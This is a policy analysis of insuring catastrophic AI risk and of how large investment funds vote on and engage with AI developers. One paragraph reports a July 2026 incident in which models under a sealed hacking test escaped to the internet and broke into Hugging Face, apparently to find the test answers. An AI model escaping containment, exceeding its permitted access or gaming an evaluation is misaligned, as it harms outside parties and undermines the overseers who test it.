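*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the plan that Cristian Trout and colleagues published in July 2026, aims to make AI cover worth billions of dollars per customer available by 2030. Its contributors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Trout, the lead author, endorses all of it. His employer, AIUC, would gain from a larger market for AI insurance and for its own safety standard.

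Trout and colleagues want insurers to set premiums by repeatedly testing each customer's system. Actuaries usually price a risk from years of past losses, but the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's losses came from systems different from today's. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool their incident records, but they expect competition to discourage this, because an insurer that has paid for good data would rather keep it to itself.

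Trout and colleagues also set out where private insurance would stop.

| Size of loss | Examples | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the low tens of billions of dollars | One provider's fault disrupts thousands of firms | Private insurers, under strain |
| Above about $50 billion | Collapse of critical infrastructure, AI-assisted biological attack, loss of control over an AI system | Mostly governments, with help from AI developers and investors |
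| Human extinction | | Nobody |

The faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed computers around the world in 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, which puts it near the top of the private range. Trout and colleagues use an estimate that Covid cost the country about $20 trillion. If an engineered pandemic did as much damage, a private layer of $50 billion would pay for 0.25% of it.

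They still hope that insuring smaller disasters will make extinction less likely, because the two can share causes. This is plausible for biological weapons, since a developer that checks who is asking its model about viruses, to prevent an attack that kills thousands, also makes an attack that kills billions harder. It is less convincing for loss of control, because an AI system capable of defeating its developers might cause no smaller incident beforehand that an insurer could have priced, and the insurer would owe nothing if the system succeeded.

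### What the withdrawal reveals

Insurers are turning away customers who want AI cover. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted it, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Insurers that give up these premiums are taking the risk seriously. Setting a low limit loses an insurer premiums, so it is stronger evidence of concern than filing an exclusion the insurer may never use.

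Insurers are mostly responding to risks short of catastrophe, however. Patents, copyright and privacy account for about a third of the AI lawsuits counted in the study that Insurance Journal cites, and Verisk's forms apply equally to a libel and a mass poisoning. A $50 million limit would make sense whether the worst possible accident cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. The exclusions are good evidence that insurers fear many claims from one faulty model, but very little evidence of what they think about the risk of human extinction.

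Nor do they put much pressure on the companies that build the models. OpenAI's standard business contract limits what it owes a customer to the fees of the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. Suppose a firm pays a developer $200,000 a year and a model error costs the firm $3 million. The developer owes at most $200,000. If the firm's insurer has excluded AI, the firm bears the other $2.8 million. Before the exclusion its insurer would have borne most of that. The developer's share is the same 7% either way. (The large developers do protect customers against some claims over copyright and other intellectual property.)

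The firm now has a stronger reason to check the model's work. It could also insist on a safer model or better terms, and if enough customers did so, developers would notice. But CSIS reports that even large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few AI developers.

An incident in July 2026 shows the difference between declining to insure a risk and supervising it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards off. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the test. They touched no customer data. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power for the community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed by the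 time CSIS wrote. Eleven days before OpenAI admitted its part, Verisk had confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Such an exclusion would not have prevented the break-in, but an insurer that expected to pay for the damage would have had a reason to inspect the test environment first.

Offering cover is not proof of confidence either. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies named AI as a priority for specialised insurance, and the state-controlled insurer PICC sells cover for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content. This is better evidence of industrial policy than of how safe Chinese officials think AI is.

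### Would a compulsory insurer do better?

In December 2025, Trout made a case for compulsory catastrophe insurance that starts with why AI developers take too little care. A developer cannot lose more than it owns, it is racing rivals for customers, and those rivals benefit from any safety research it pays for. It may also expect a government rescue, and founders of young companies tend to be optimistic.

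For the same reasons, he does not expect catastrophe insurance to appear on its own. A developer that underestimates a disaster, or expects others to pay for it, will not spend millions on cover while its rivals spend nothing. Insurers have no past losses on which to base a price. They can sell modest policies for a small new risk and learn from the claims, but they usually stop covering a risk that could bankrupt them, as they did with terrorism after 2001.

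A badly designed law would not fix this, so Trout compares two.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and users of AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| Required cover | About $100 million, for many kinds of harm | At least $2 billion, for named catastrophes |
| Can the insurer exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| Can a developer use its own captive? | Yes | No |
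| Result Trout expects | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims | One specialist insurer studies the risk closely |

Trout expects no ordinary insurer to offer $2 billion of cover, so under his proposal the government would invite the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, it would compel insurance companies to set up a joint pool. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers, who understand the models better than any underwriter.

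Such a mutual would give developers a financial stake in each other's conduct, whereas at present a rival's accident may even bring them new customers. With six equal members, a $2 billion accident at one would eventually cost each about $333 million. But Google's parent company takes in that much revenue in less than a day, so the threat might not change its plans. A larger effect would have to come from the mutual's power to refuse cover, if the law barred uninsured developers from operating.

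The policy limit is a harder problem, as it was for the chemical plant, because the insurer has no stake in damage beyond its $2 billion. Trout replies that beyond some level of damage, a higher limit would lead to little extra care, since the precautions against a $2 billion accident are much the same as those against a larger one. That seems right for stolen models and many kinds of misuse. It is doubtful when the precaution is to delay a model or not build it, because a year's delay could easily cost a developer more than $2 billion.

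#### The evidence from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote the earlier critique of insurers as regulators with Kenneth Abraham, published a study of cyber insurance with Josephine Wolff of Tufts University in 2025. According to CSIS's summary, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them unevenly, and arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to struggle too, because it will be hard to tell careful developers from careless ones.

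Trout concedes the difficulty but says a government agency would face it too. An insurer that cannot measure each developer's care can still require specific precautions, as cyber insurers came to require a second proof of identity at login. It can also base premiums on the size of a developer's business. That would not reward care, but it would make expansion more expensive, which Trout considers useful if competition is pushing developers to release products too fast.

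The evidence from cyber insurance weighs most against the ordinary AI insurance now on sale, because several insurers compete for many small customers, much like in the cyber market. Trout's mandate would have only a handful of customers and one insurer, with no rivals to undercut it. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about measurement still apply to the mandate, and recent events strengthen them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most advanced models because releases were limited and tests were outdated.

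A mutual could learn more about its members' risks, but only by relying on their engineers, and the members would be fierce rivals. The American power companies that founded the nuclear industry's mutual mostly served separate regions, so they had little to gain from each other's secrets or delays, whereas AI developers have a great deal to gain from both. A joint pool of outside insurers would be more independent but know less, and Trout himself expects it to put less into preventing losses. Compulsory insurance would probably make developers somewhat more careful about misuse and security, but it would be a poor substitute for a regulator that could stop a dangerous project.

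#### A federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. Developers and insurers would pay first, the AI industry would share a second layer through payments after the event, and the government would stand behind both. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear scheme, which CSIS prefers to the terrorism programme because the terrorism programme is partly a subsidy. CSIS mainly worries that a shortage of insurance will slow the adoption of AI. Fathom, a non-profit, funded the paper and developed another of its recommendations, which is to license private bodies to verify AI systems.

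Nuclear reactors stand at known sites under a single regulator, but a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. Congress would therefore have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who declares one. Otherwise victims could spend years in court, as Merck did. CSIS wants the government to build a database of AI incidents first, because without one nobody could judge how large the backstop should be. Despite their doubts about insurers, Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to make companies report incidents in a standard form.

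The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about uninsurable AI will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is forming. CSIS replies that, if so, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a guarantee has value to the people it protects even in years when nobody uses it, and developers that rely on one have less reason to be careful. If the chance of a $100 billion loss beyond private cover were 0.1% a year, the promise to pay it would be worth about $100 million a year. Congress could charge developers that sum, and more to those with weaker safety testing, instead of providing the guarantee for free as it did with terrorism.

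## The funds that own AI developers: holdings, votes and influence

A universal owner, which holds shares in nearly every large company, cannot avoid exposure to AI the way an insurer can by excluding it from a policy. But it may also own part of an AI developer, in which case it can vote at the developer's shareholder meetings and talk to its managers.

### What a universal owner gains by acting

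Suppose the world's companies are worth $100 trillion and a fund owns 1.5% of each of them. One AI developer could delay a new model for extra testing, which would cost it $15 billion in profit. The delay would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that destroyed $40 trillion of company value, an expected loss of $40 billion.

The fund's share of the prevented loss is $600 million and its share of the lost profit is $225 million, so it gains $375 million from the delay. An investor that owned 1.5% of the developer and nothing else would lose about $200 million, even after allowing for the developer's own losses in the accident, and would vote against the delay.

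The developer will not delay just because one shareholder would like it to, so the fund has to campaign. If s is the fund's share of every company, H the expected harm prevented, L the developer's lost profit, p the chance that the campaign succeeds and C its cost, then

fund's expected gain = p × s × (H − L) − C

With a 5% chance of success and a cost of $5 million in staff, lawyers and damaged relations, the fund can expect to gain $13.75 million. A fund that owned 0.1% of every company would expect to lose $3.75 million on the same campaign, because it would pay the full cost for a much smaller share of the benefit. The break-even share is 0.4%, and very few funds are that large. The campaign would be worth $1.25 billion to all owners combined, or 250 times its cost, but most funds would be right to skip it if they counted only their own gains and costs.

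Even a large fund may not campaign if it hopes another large fund will pay for one. Suppose two funds each own 1.5% of a developer, and one campaign has a 5% chance of success, which a second raises only to 6%. The table gives one fund's expected gain.

| | Other fund campaigns | Other fund waits |
|---|---|---|
| This fund campaigns | $17.5 million | $13.75 million |
| This fund waits | $18.75 million | nothing |

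Each fund should campaign if it expects the other to wait, and wait if it expects the other to campaign. If each expects the other to campaign, neither does. They could do better by agreeing to split the cost of one campaign, an arrangement that would be worth $16.25 million to each.

If listed rivals gained $12 billion of the developer's lost profit, the fund would lose only $45 million, because it owns shares in the rivals too. But the rivals might then release an equally dangerous model, in which case the delay would have prevented little or no harm. So a universal owner has a stronger case for pressing all the developers at once, or asking governments for a rule that binds them all, than for pressing one.

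Even for a very large fund, the calculation has two weaknesses. It counts only harm that reaches company values, so a disaster that killed millions of people in a country with few listed companies would barely change the result. The fund also has to estimate H, which Norway's published stress tests in effect set at zero because they include no AI disaster.

### Buying in

GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, chose to buy a large stake in Anthropic. It invested more than $4.5 billion over three funding rounds, which valued the company at $183 billion, $380 billion and $965 billion, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, GIC's holding of about 1% was worth around $15 billion at the offer price. The next day, Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology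 investment group, wrote that the fund was one of Anthropic's largest investors and would stay invested "through the IPO and beyond" (Chong, *‘IPO and beyond’*, 2026). He added that GIC was using its global network to help the company expand.

Other long-lived institutions own stakes in developers. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and Qatar's sovereign fund joined GIC in the round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI. University endowments and foundations often hold such companies through venture capital funds, which leaves them without a vote at the companies themselves. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that several of these funds stand to make at least ten times their money on Anthropic.

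Norway's fund closely follows an index of listed shares, so it buys shares in AI developers more or less automatically once they join the index. SpaceX, which also builds AI models, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to *Anthropic's listing draws massive interest from S'pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026). A fund run this way can come to own shares in SpaceX and Anthropic without anyone there judging whether either company is safe.

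In a survey of 800 institutional investors, 96% were investing in AI or the industries that supply it. Majority Action, an American group that campaigns for investors to use their votes, cites the survey in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026).

Anthropic priced the shares in its initial public offering at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). It sold 980 million shares, about 19% more than planned, and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock-market debut. The price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Lim reports that investors had asked for six to seven times as many shares as were on offer. Eight days before setting the price, Anthropic had told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for progress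 accelerated by AI. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done.

The price shows that investors expected large profits, but their orders don't show whether they cared about the danger. The filing could worry a safety researcher and please a shareholder for the same reason, since faster progress may also mean faster sales growth.

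An investor who fears that AI will cause human extinction could still buy shares in AI developers, because extinction would make a safe bond as worthless as the shares. Someone who expects AI to take their income has a further reason to buy, since the shares may work as a hedge.

Declining to invest would not have slowed the company down either. Investors ordered six times as many shares as were on offer, so another would have bought whatever a worried fund turned down.

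GIC's earlier purchases of new Anthropic shares are slightly better evidence of its views on AI risk, because a company keeps the money from new shares, whereas the price of an existing Alphabet share goes to the seller. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). An investor who thought AI was moving too fast would be helping to speed it up by buying new shares, but one who thought Anthropic more careful than its rivals could believe that the money made a catastrophe less likely. GIC's purchases are consistent with either view. Any conditions it attached to them would be much better evidence.

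### What owners ask of the companies

Some funds have written down what they expect of companies that build or use AI. Norway's fund and the British asset manager Legal & General both published expectations in 2023. Railpen, which runs the pensions of British railway workers, added AI to its voting policy for 2025, as did the public pension funds of San Francisco and Vermont. Majority Action quotes the wording of all five.

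| Owner | What it asks for | The nearest it comes to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | Boards answerable for AI, systems that companies can explain, regular independent checks | Extra controls on systems that pose "particularly severe risks" to people or society |
| Legal & General | A named director or committee in charge, yearly training for the board | Companies should identify "high-risk" systems and consider outside assessments |
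| Railpen | Accountability for social and environmental effects, in proportion to the risk | A possible vote against a director after "egregious social impact" |
| San Francisco | Ethical frameworks, disclosure of the board's role | A possible vote against directors after material harm to shareholders |
| Vermont | Disclosure of how the board oversees AI, bias and fairness | A review of directors after material harm to shareholders |

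None of the passages names loss of control over an AI system, or the use of one to kill large numbers of people. Norway comes closest, asking companies to study what would happen if a system failed, to explain how their systems fit human values and intent, and to ensure "effective human oversight and control". A developer could reasonably read that as covering a system that resists being switched off. But the phrase follows a list of privacy, security and non-discrimination, and it more likely means that people should be able to check and overrule a system's decisions. Railpen states its concerns more precisely: discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy, emissions and lost jobs.

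These are real harms, and a policy that covers every company from supermarkets to chipmakers has to concentrate on common ones. The timing is a bigger problem. San Francisco and Vermont would consider voting against directors only after shareholders had suffered, and Railpen wants evidence of both social harm and weak governance. Waiting for harm works for a biased hiring tool, which a company can withdraw before the next annual meeting. After a catastrophe, the company may never hold another annual meeting, and replacing a director there would do little to repair the damage.

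In February 2026 Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest asset managers or 25 largest public pension funds in America explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. It blames narrow readings of fiduciary duty, political attacks on investors who consider social and environmental questions, and the lack of federal rules on AI. It expects new state laws to make the subject easier to raise, because a trustee can always defend asking whether a company is obeying the law.

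Funds can raise AI with companies even if their voting policies don't mention it. CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' fund, spoke to 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effect on jobs in shops, restaurants and hospitals, and Connecticut's pension funds are asking companies similar questions. A coalition led by Amundi, Fidelity International and other managers has pressed the largest technology companies on AI and human rights since 2022. Federated Hermes, another manager, lists AI safety among its themes but concentrates on firms that build AI into business software, partly because smaller companies are more willing to talk. It argues that these firms decide how people use the models. This focus is sensible for most harms, but loss of control over AI is least likely to begin at these firms.

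### The votes

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to the annual meeting, usually asking for a report or a change in how the board works. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for proposals about AI fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

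Proposals that came back for a second year did about as well as before, which suggests that investors are not losing interest in the subject.

| Proposal | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data centres and climate targets | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Report on the use of outside data to train AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Report on the use of outside data to train AI | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
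| Average of all AI proposals | All three | 9.8% | 7.6% |

Average support therefore seems to have fallen between 2025 and 2026 mostly because the mix of proposals changed. There were ten or more proposals for the first time in 2026, and some of the new ones were very unpopular. A proposal that Alphabet's audit committee should oversee AI got 3.7%. One asking Amazon for a workers' advisory council on AI got 0.001%, and it may have been raised at the meeting, since it is missing from the ballot items on which Norway's fund recorded its votes. If the Amazon proposal is one of ten in the average, leaving it out would raise the figure from 7.6% to 8.4%. The earlier drop from 21.4% is harder to explain this way, because Glass Lewis does not give matching figures for repeated proposals.

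A figure of about 27% for Meta in 2026 matches the 26.5% of votes in favour of giving every share one vote, which is a different kind of proposal. Meta's founder and Alphabet's founders hold special shares with ten votes each. At the time of the 2026 meetings, they controlled 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, while owning less than a fifth of either company's economic value.

Removing the founders' votes gives a fairer idea of what other investors think. If the founders opposed the proposal on training data and everybody else voted, its 10.2% at Meta amounts to about 26% of the remaining votes, and its 12.3% at Alphabet to a similar share. Majority Action finds the same gap across American companies. Of 18 AI proposals put to a vote in 2025, eight won more than 20% of independent votes and five won more than 30%. A quarter of outside votes is a respectable minority, though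 a report on training data is a modest request.

The AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes covered data, emissions, jobs, discrimination, deepfakes and the board's duties, and none was about catastrophe. Boardroom Alpha lists similar AI proposals at Alphabet in 2026, on board oversight, misinformation and data use. Shareholders don't need a large holding to file a proposal, so expense cannot explain why no pension fund asked a developer how it would detect a model that was deceiving its testers. Funds may prefer to raise such questions in private, or may never have thought of them as a matter for an annual meeting.

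### How Norway voted

Norway's fund publishes its votes before each meeting, with reasons, so its record is unusually easy to examine. In 2025 it followed the board's recommendation on 94% of resolutions and backed 23% of shareholder proposals on sustainability, according to ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026). By IPE's count, the fund supported 73 such proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before.

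Norges Bank Investment Management backed five of ten shareholder proposals at Meta in May 2026. One asked the company to assess the privacy risks of using people's AI chatbot conversations to target advertisements at them. The others covered equal voting rights, publishing results by class of share, human rights, and antisemitism on Meta's platforms. The fund manager opposed the proposals on training data and data centres because it saw no significant gaps in what Meta already does or reports, according to its voting record. It supported Mark Zuckerberg's re-election and withheld its vote from only one director, John Elkann, because it thought he had too little time for the job.

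At Amazon it voted against all four shareholder proposals on its record, including the one on data centres and climate targets. At Palantir, which makes software that armies and governments use to analyse large amounts of data, it supported all three, two on human rights and one on political spending. It also voted for every director, including the founders Alex Karp and Peter Thiel.

In June, Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported a proposal for Alphabet to report on whether governments could use its cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship or targeting. The more than 40 investors behind the proposal had direct holdings of $2.2 billion, or 0.05% of the company (Nolan 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the group, said Norway's support showed that the concern went beyond "a handful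 of investors picking on Alphabet". Alphabet replied that its disclosures were already adequate. Two Jewish organisations urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, arguing that it singled out Israel.

These votes show that the fund will vote against a board over AI's effects on people's rights. This concern is closer to catastrophic misuse than anything in San Francisco's policy, since a company that cannot see how an army uses its models cannot stop the worst uses. But the fund did not oppose any director over AI at Meta, Amazon or Palantir, although it was willing to oppose one for having too many other commitments.

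Its voting guidelines would also limit its support for a tougher proposal. The fund backs well-founded requests for reasonable disclosure and rejects any proposal that seems to impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods. It might support a request that a developer report on its plans in case it loses control of a model. But it would probably reject a request that the developer stop training a model once a stated danger sign appeared, even though such a commitment could prevent a disaster.

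### Limits on a shareholder's power

Norway's fund owns 1.2% of Meta's shares but has only 0.5% of the votes, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* (2026). The fund has 1.22% of Palantir's shares and 0.89% of the votes, and ThePrint reports that Palantir's three founders control the board in perpetuity. Universal Asset Owners (2026) calls this the "universal owner's bind", since the fund bears part of the harm a company does but cannot outvote its founder.

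In the worked example, the founders' control lowers p, the chance of success. If p drops from 5% to 1%, the 1.5% fund's expected gain of $13.75 million becomes an expected loss of $1.25 million, although the danger is the same. Shareholders can still embarrass a founder, and funds can reasonably hope that a large protest will lead to a private concession. But a founder who thinks a safety measure would lose the market to a rival can put up with a lot of embarrassment.

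Outside investors mostly want equal voting rights. Assuming everybody else voted, about two-thirds of the votes that the founders did not control at Meta and Alphabet in 2026 supported the change. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, a data company's analysis, puts support at Alphabet at 96%, excluding all ten-vote shares, even those the founders do not own.

Shareholders still approved every item that Alphabet's board proposed and rejected every item it opposed, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Railpen announced beforehand in its *PRE-declaration* (2026) that it would vote for Meta to publish its voting results by class of share, which would make such estimates unnecessary.

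In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and designed it to eventually choose a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders cannot take over a board built this way, whether they want more caution or less. A universal owner might welcome the trust, because the directors it chooses are freer than most to accept a delay that costs shareholders money. But the owner has to rely on the trustees' judgement and has no practical way to replace them if they get it wrong.

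The rules on shareholder proposals matter more at companies without a controlling founder. American companies that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, whether they would object. The SEC stopped reviewing most of these requests for the 2026 season. According to Glass Lewis, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none did. Alphabet gave notice of one exclusion and Meta of none, so companies in general did not rush to exclude proposals. But Amazon has no founder with a majority of the votes, so of the three companies, its exclusions matter most to outside shareholders.

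Fiduciary duty is a weaker obstacle than trustees often suggest, at least for the largest funds. Norway's Ministry of Finance states in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) that the fund's aim is the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. A campaign that prevented $40 billion of harm for $15 billion of lost profit would serve that aim by raising the return on the fund as a whole. The trustee would struggle to prove this, because the $15 billion would appear in the developer's accounts while the $40 billion rests on an estimated probability. An American trustee who expects to be sued or summoned by a hostile legislature has good reason to avoid relying on such an estimate.

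Norway's managers also have to consider foreign governments. The fund's decision to sell its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar caused a backlash in 2025. In February 2026 the central bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said the fund faced conflicting expectations at home and abroad, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026). A public fight with an American AI developer could cost the fund far more than the $5 million in the example.

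Some managers are also using AI to decide how to vote. Majority Action reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced their voting advisers with internal AI systems. It warns that a system trained on past votes and ordinary financial measures will handle risks to the whole economy badly. The danger is greatest for questions that shareholders have never voted on, such as the risk of an AI catastrophe.

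### The talks nobody counts

Large investors often say that their votes are a poor measure of their influence. They talk to directors several times a year and vote against them only when the talks fail, so a concession won in private doesn't appear in a fund's voting record. GIC, with 1% of Anthropic and a working relationship with its managers, probably has more influence over the company than it could get from a shareholder proposal. Directors are also more likely to be frank about a security failure in private than in a report that competitors and hackers can read.

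This is a fair reply, and it means the 2026 votes don't show that funds have ignored catastrophic risk. But it isn't evidence that they have raised it. The conversations that funds do describe are about jobs, emissions and human rights. Norway's fund has published how many companies it talked to about climate change and how many of those later set targets, without breaking any confidences. A fund could do the same for AI by reporting how many developers it had asked about loss of control, how many had answered, and how many had then changed anything.

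The influence of private talks also depends on what the investor can do if they fail. An owner with half a per cent of the votes can threaten to make its objections public or to sell. Norway's fund does sell shares because of risk, and Norges Bank Investment Management's *Ansvarlig forvaltning 2025* reports 58 such sales in 2025. But selling a developer's shares would not reduce the danger, and the fund would lose its vote.

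### Norway's ethics review

Norway is now reconsidering when its fund should talk to companies, sell its shares or refuse to invest. When the government suspended new ethical exclusions in November 2025, it appointed a committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, to review the rules. The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026, according to regjeringen.no's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026).

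Before the suspension, an independent Council on Ethics identified companies at risk of serious ethical breaches and recommended whether the fund should exclude them. Under the temporary rules the council passes its information to Norges Bank and gives no such advice, according to Etikkrådet's *Årsmelding 2025*, the council's annual report. The committee would make much of this permanent. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the business school where one of the members teaches, summarises the proposals:

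- The council would still judge the risk of serious breaches, but Norges Bank would choose what to do about them.
- The bank would normally try to influence a company first, and exclude it if that failed.
- The bank would continue to publish exclusions and the reasons for them.
- The bank would plan for conflicts that escalate into war, and rehearse its response.

Investors are right to talk to an AI developer before selling its shares, but they can influence it more easily if it fears a sale. Under the old system, an independent council could embarrass both the company and the bank by recommending exclusion. The new system would leave the choice to the bank alone, and the bank has just advised the ministry to accept the fund's heavy concentration in a few large companies, most of them American technology firms. The council could still tell the bank that a developer was taking unacceptable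 risks with other people's lives, if its criteria covered such conduct.

The committee's most disputed proposal would loosen the fund's long-standing ban on owning companies that make nuclear weapons. The ban is one of the few cases in which a large investor has given up holdings because of a weapon that could end civilisation. The proposal would exempt companies based in countries that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several American and European defence companies could then return to the portfolio.

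Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, calls it a paradox that Norway relies on the alliance's nuclear deterrent while its fund cannot invest in the companies that make that deterrent credible. Fawzi Warsame, the head of the Labour Party's youth wing, replied that "we can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity" (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

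The committee could make this proposal and still take nuclear war seriously. If deterrence makes war less likely, owning the companies that supply it is consistent with fearing war. If it doesn't, Norway's refusal to hold the shares still hasn't removed any warheads. A fund that owns AI developers can similarly argue that a careful developer in a democratic country is the best protection against a reckless one elsewhere. That may be true, but a fund could say it about any developer it owns, and it would need to ask the company hard questions to find out whether the claim holds.

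The report now goes out for consultation, after which the government will make its own proposal. Labour depends on the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both oppose the nuclear exception, so it may be dropped. The first reactions were almost entirely about nuclear weapons. Letting Norges Bank choose between talking to a company and selling its shares would matter more for AI, and that change may pass with much less argument.
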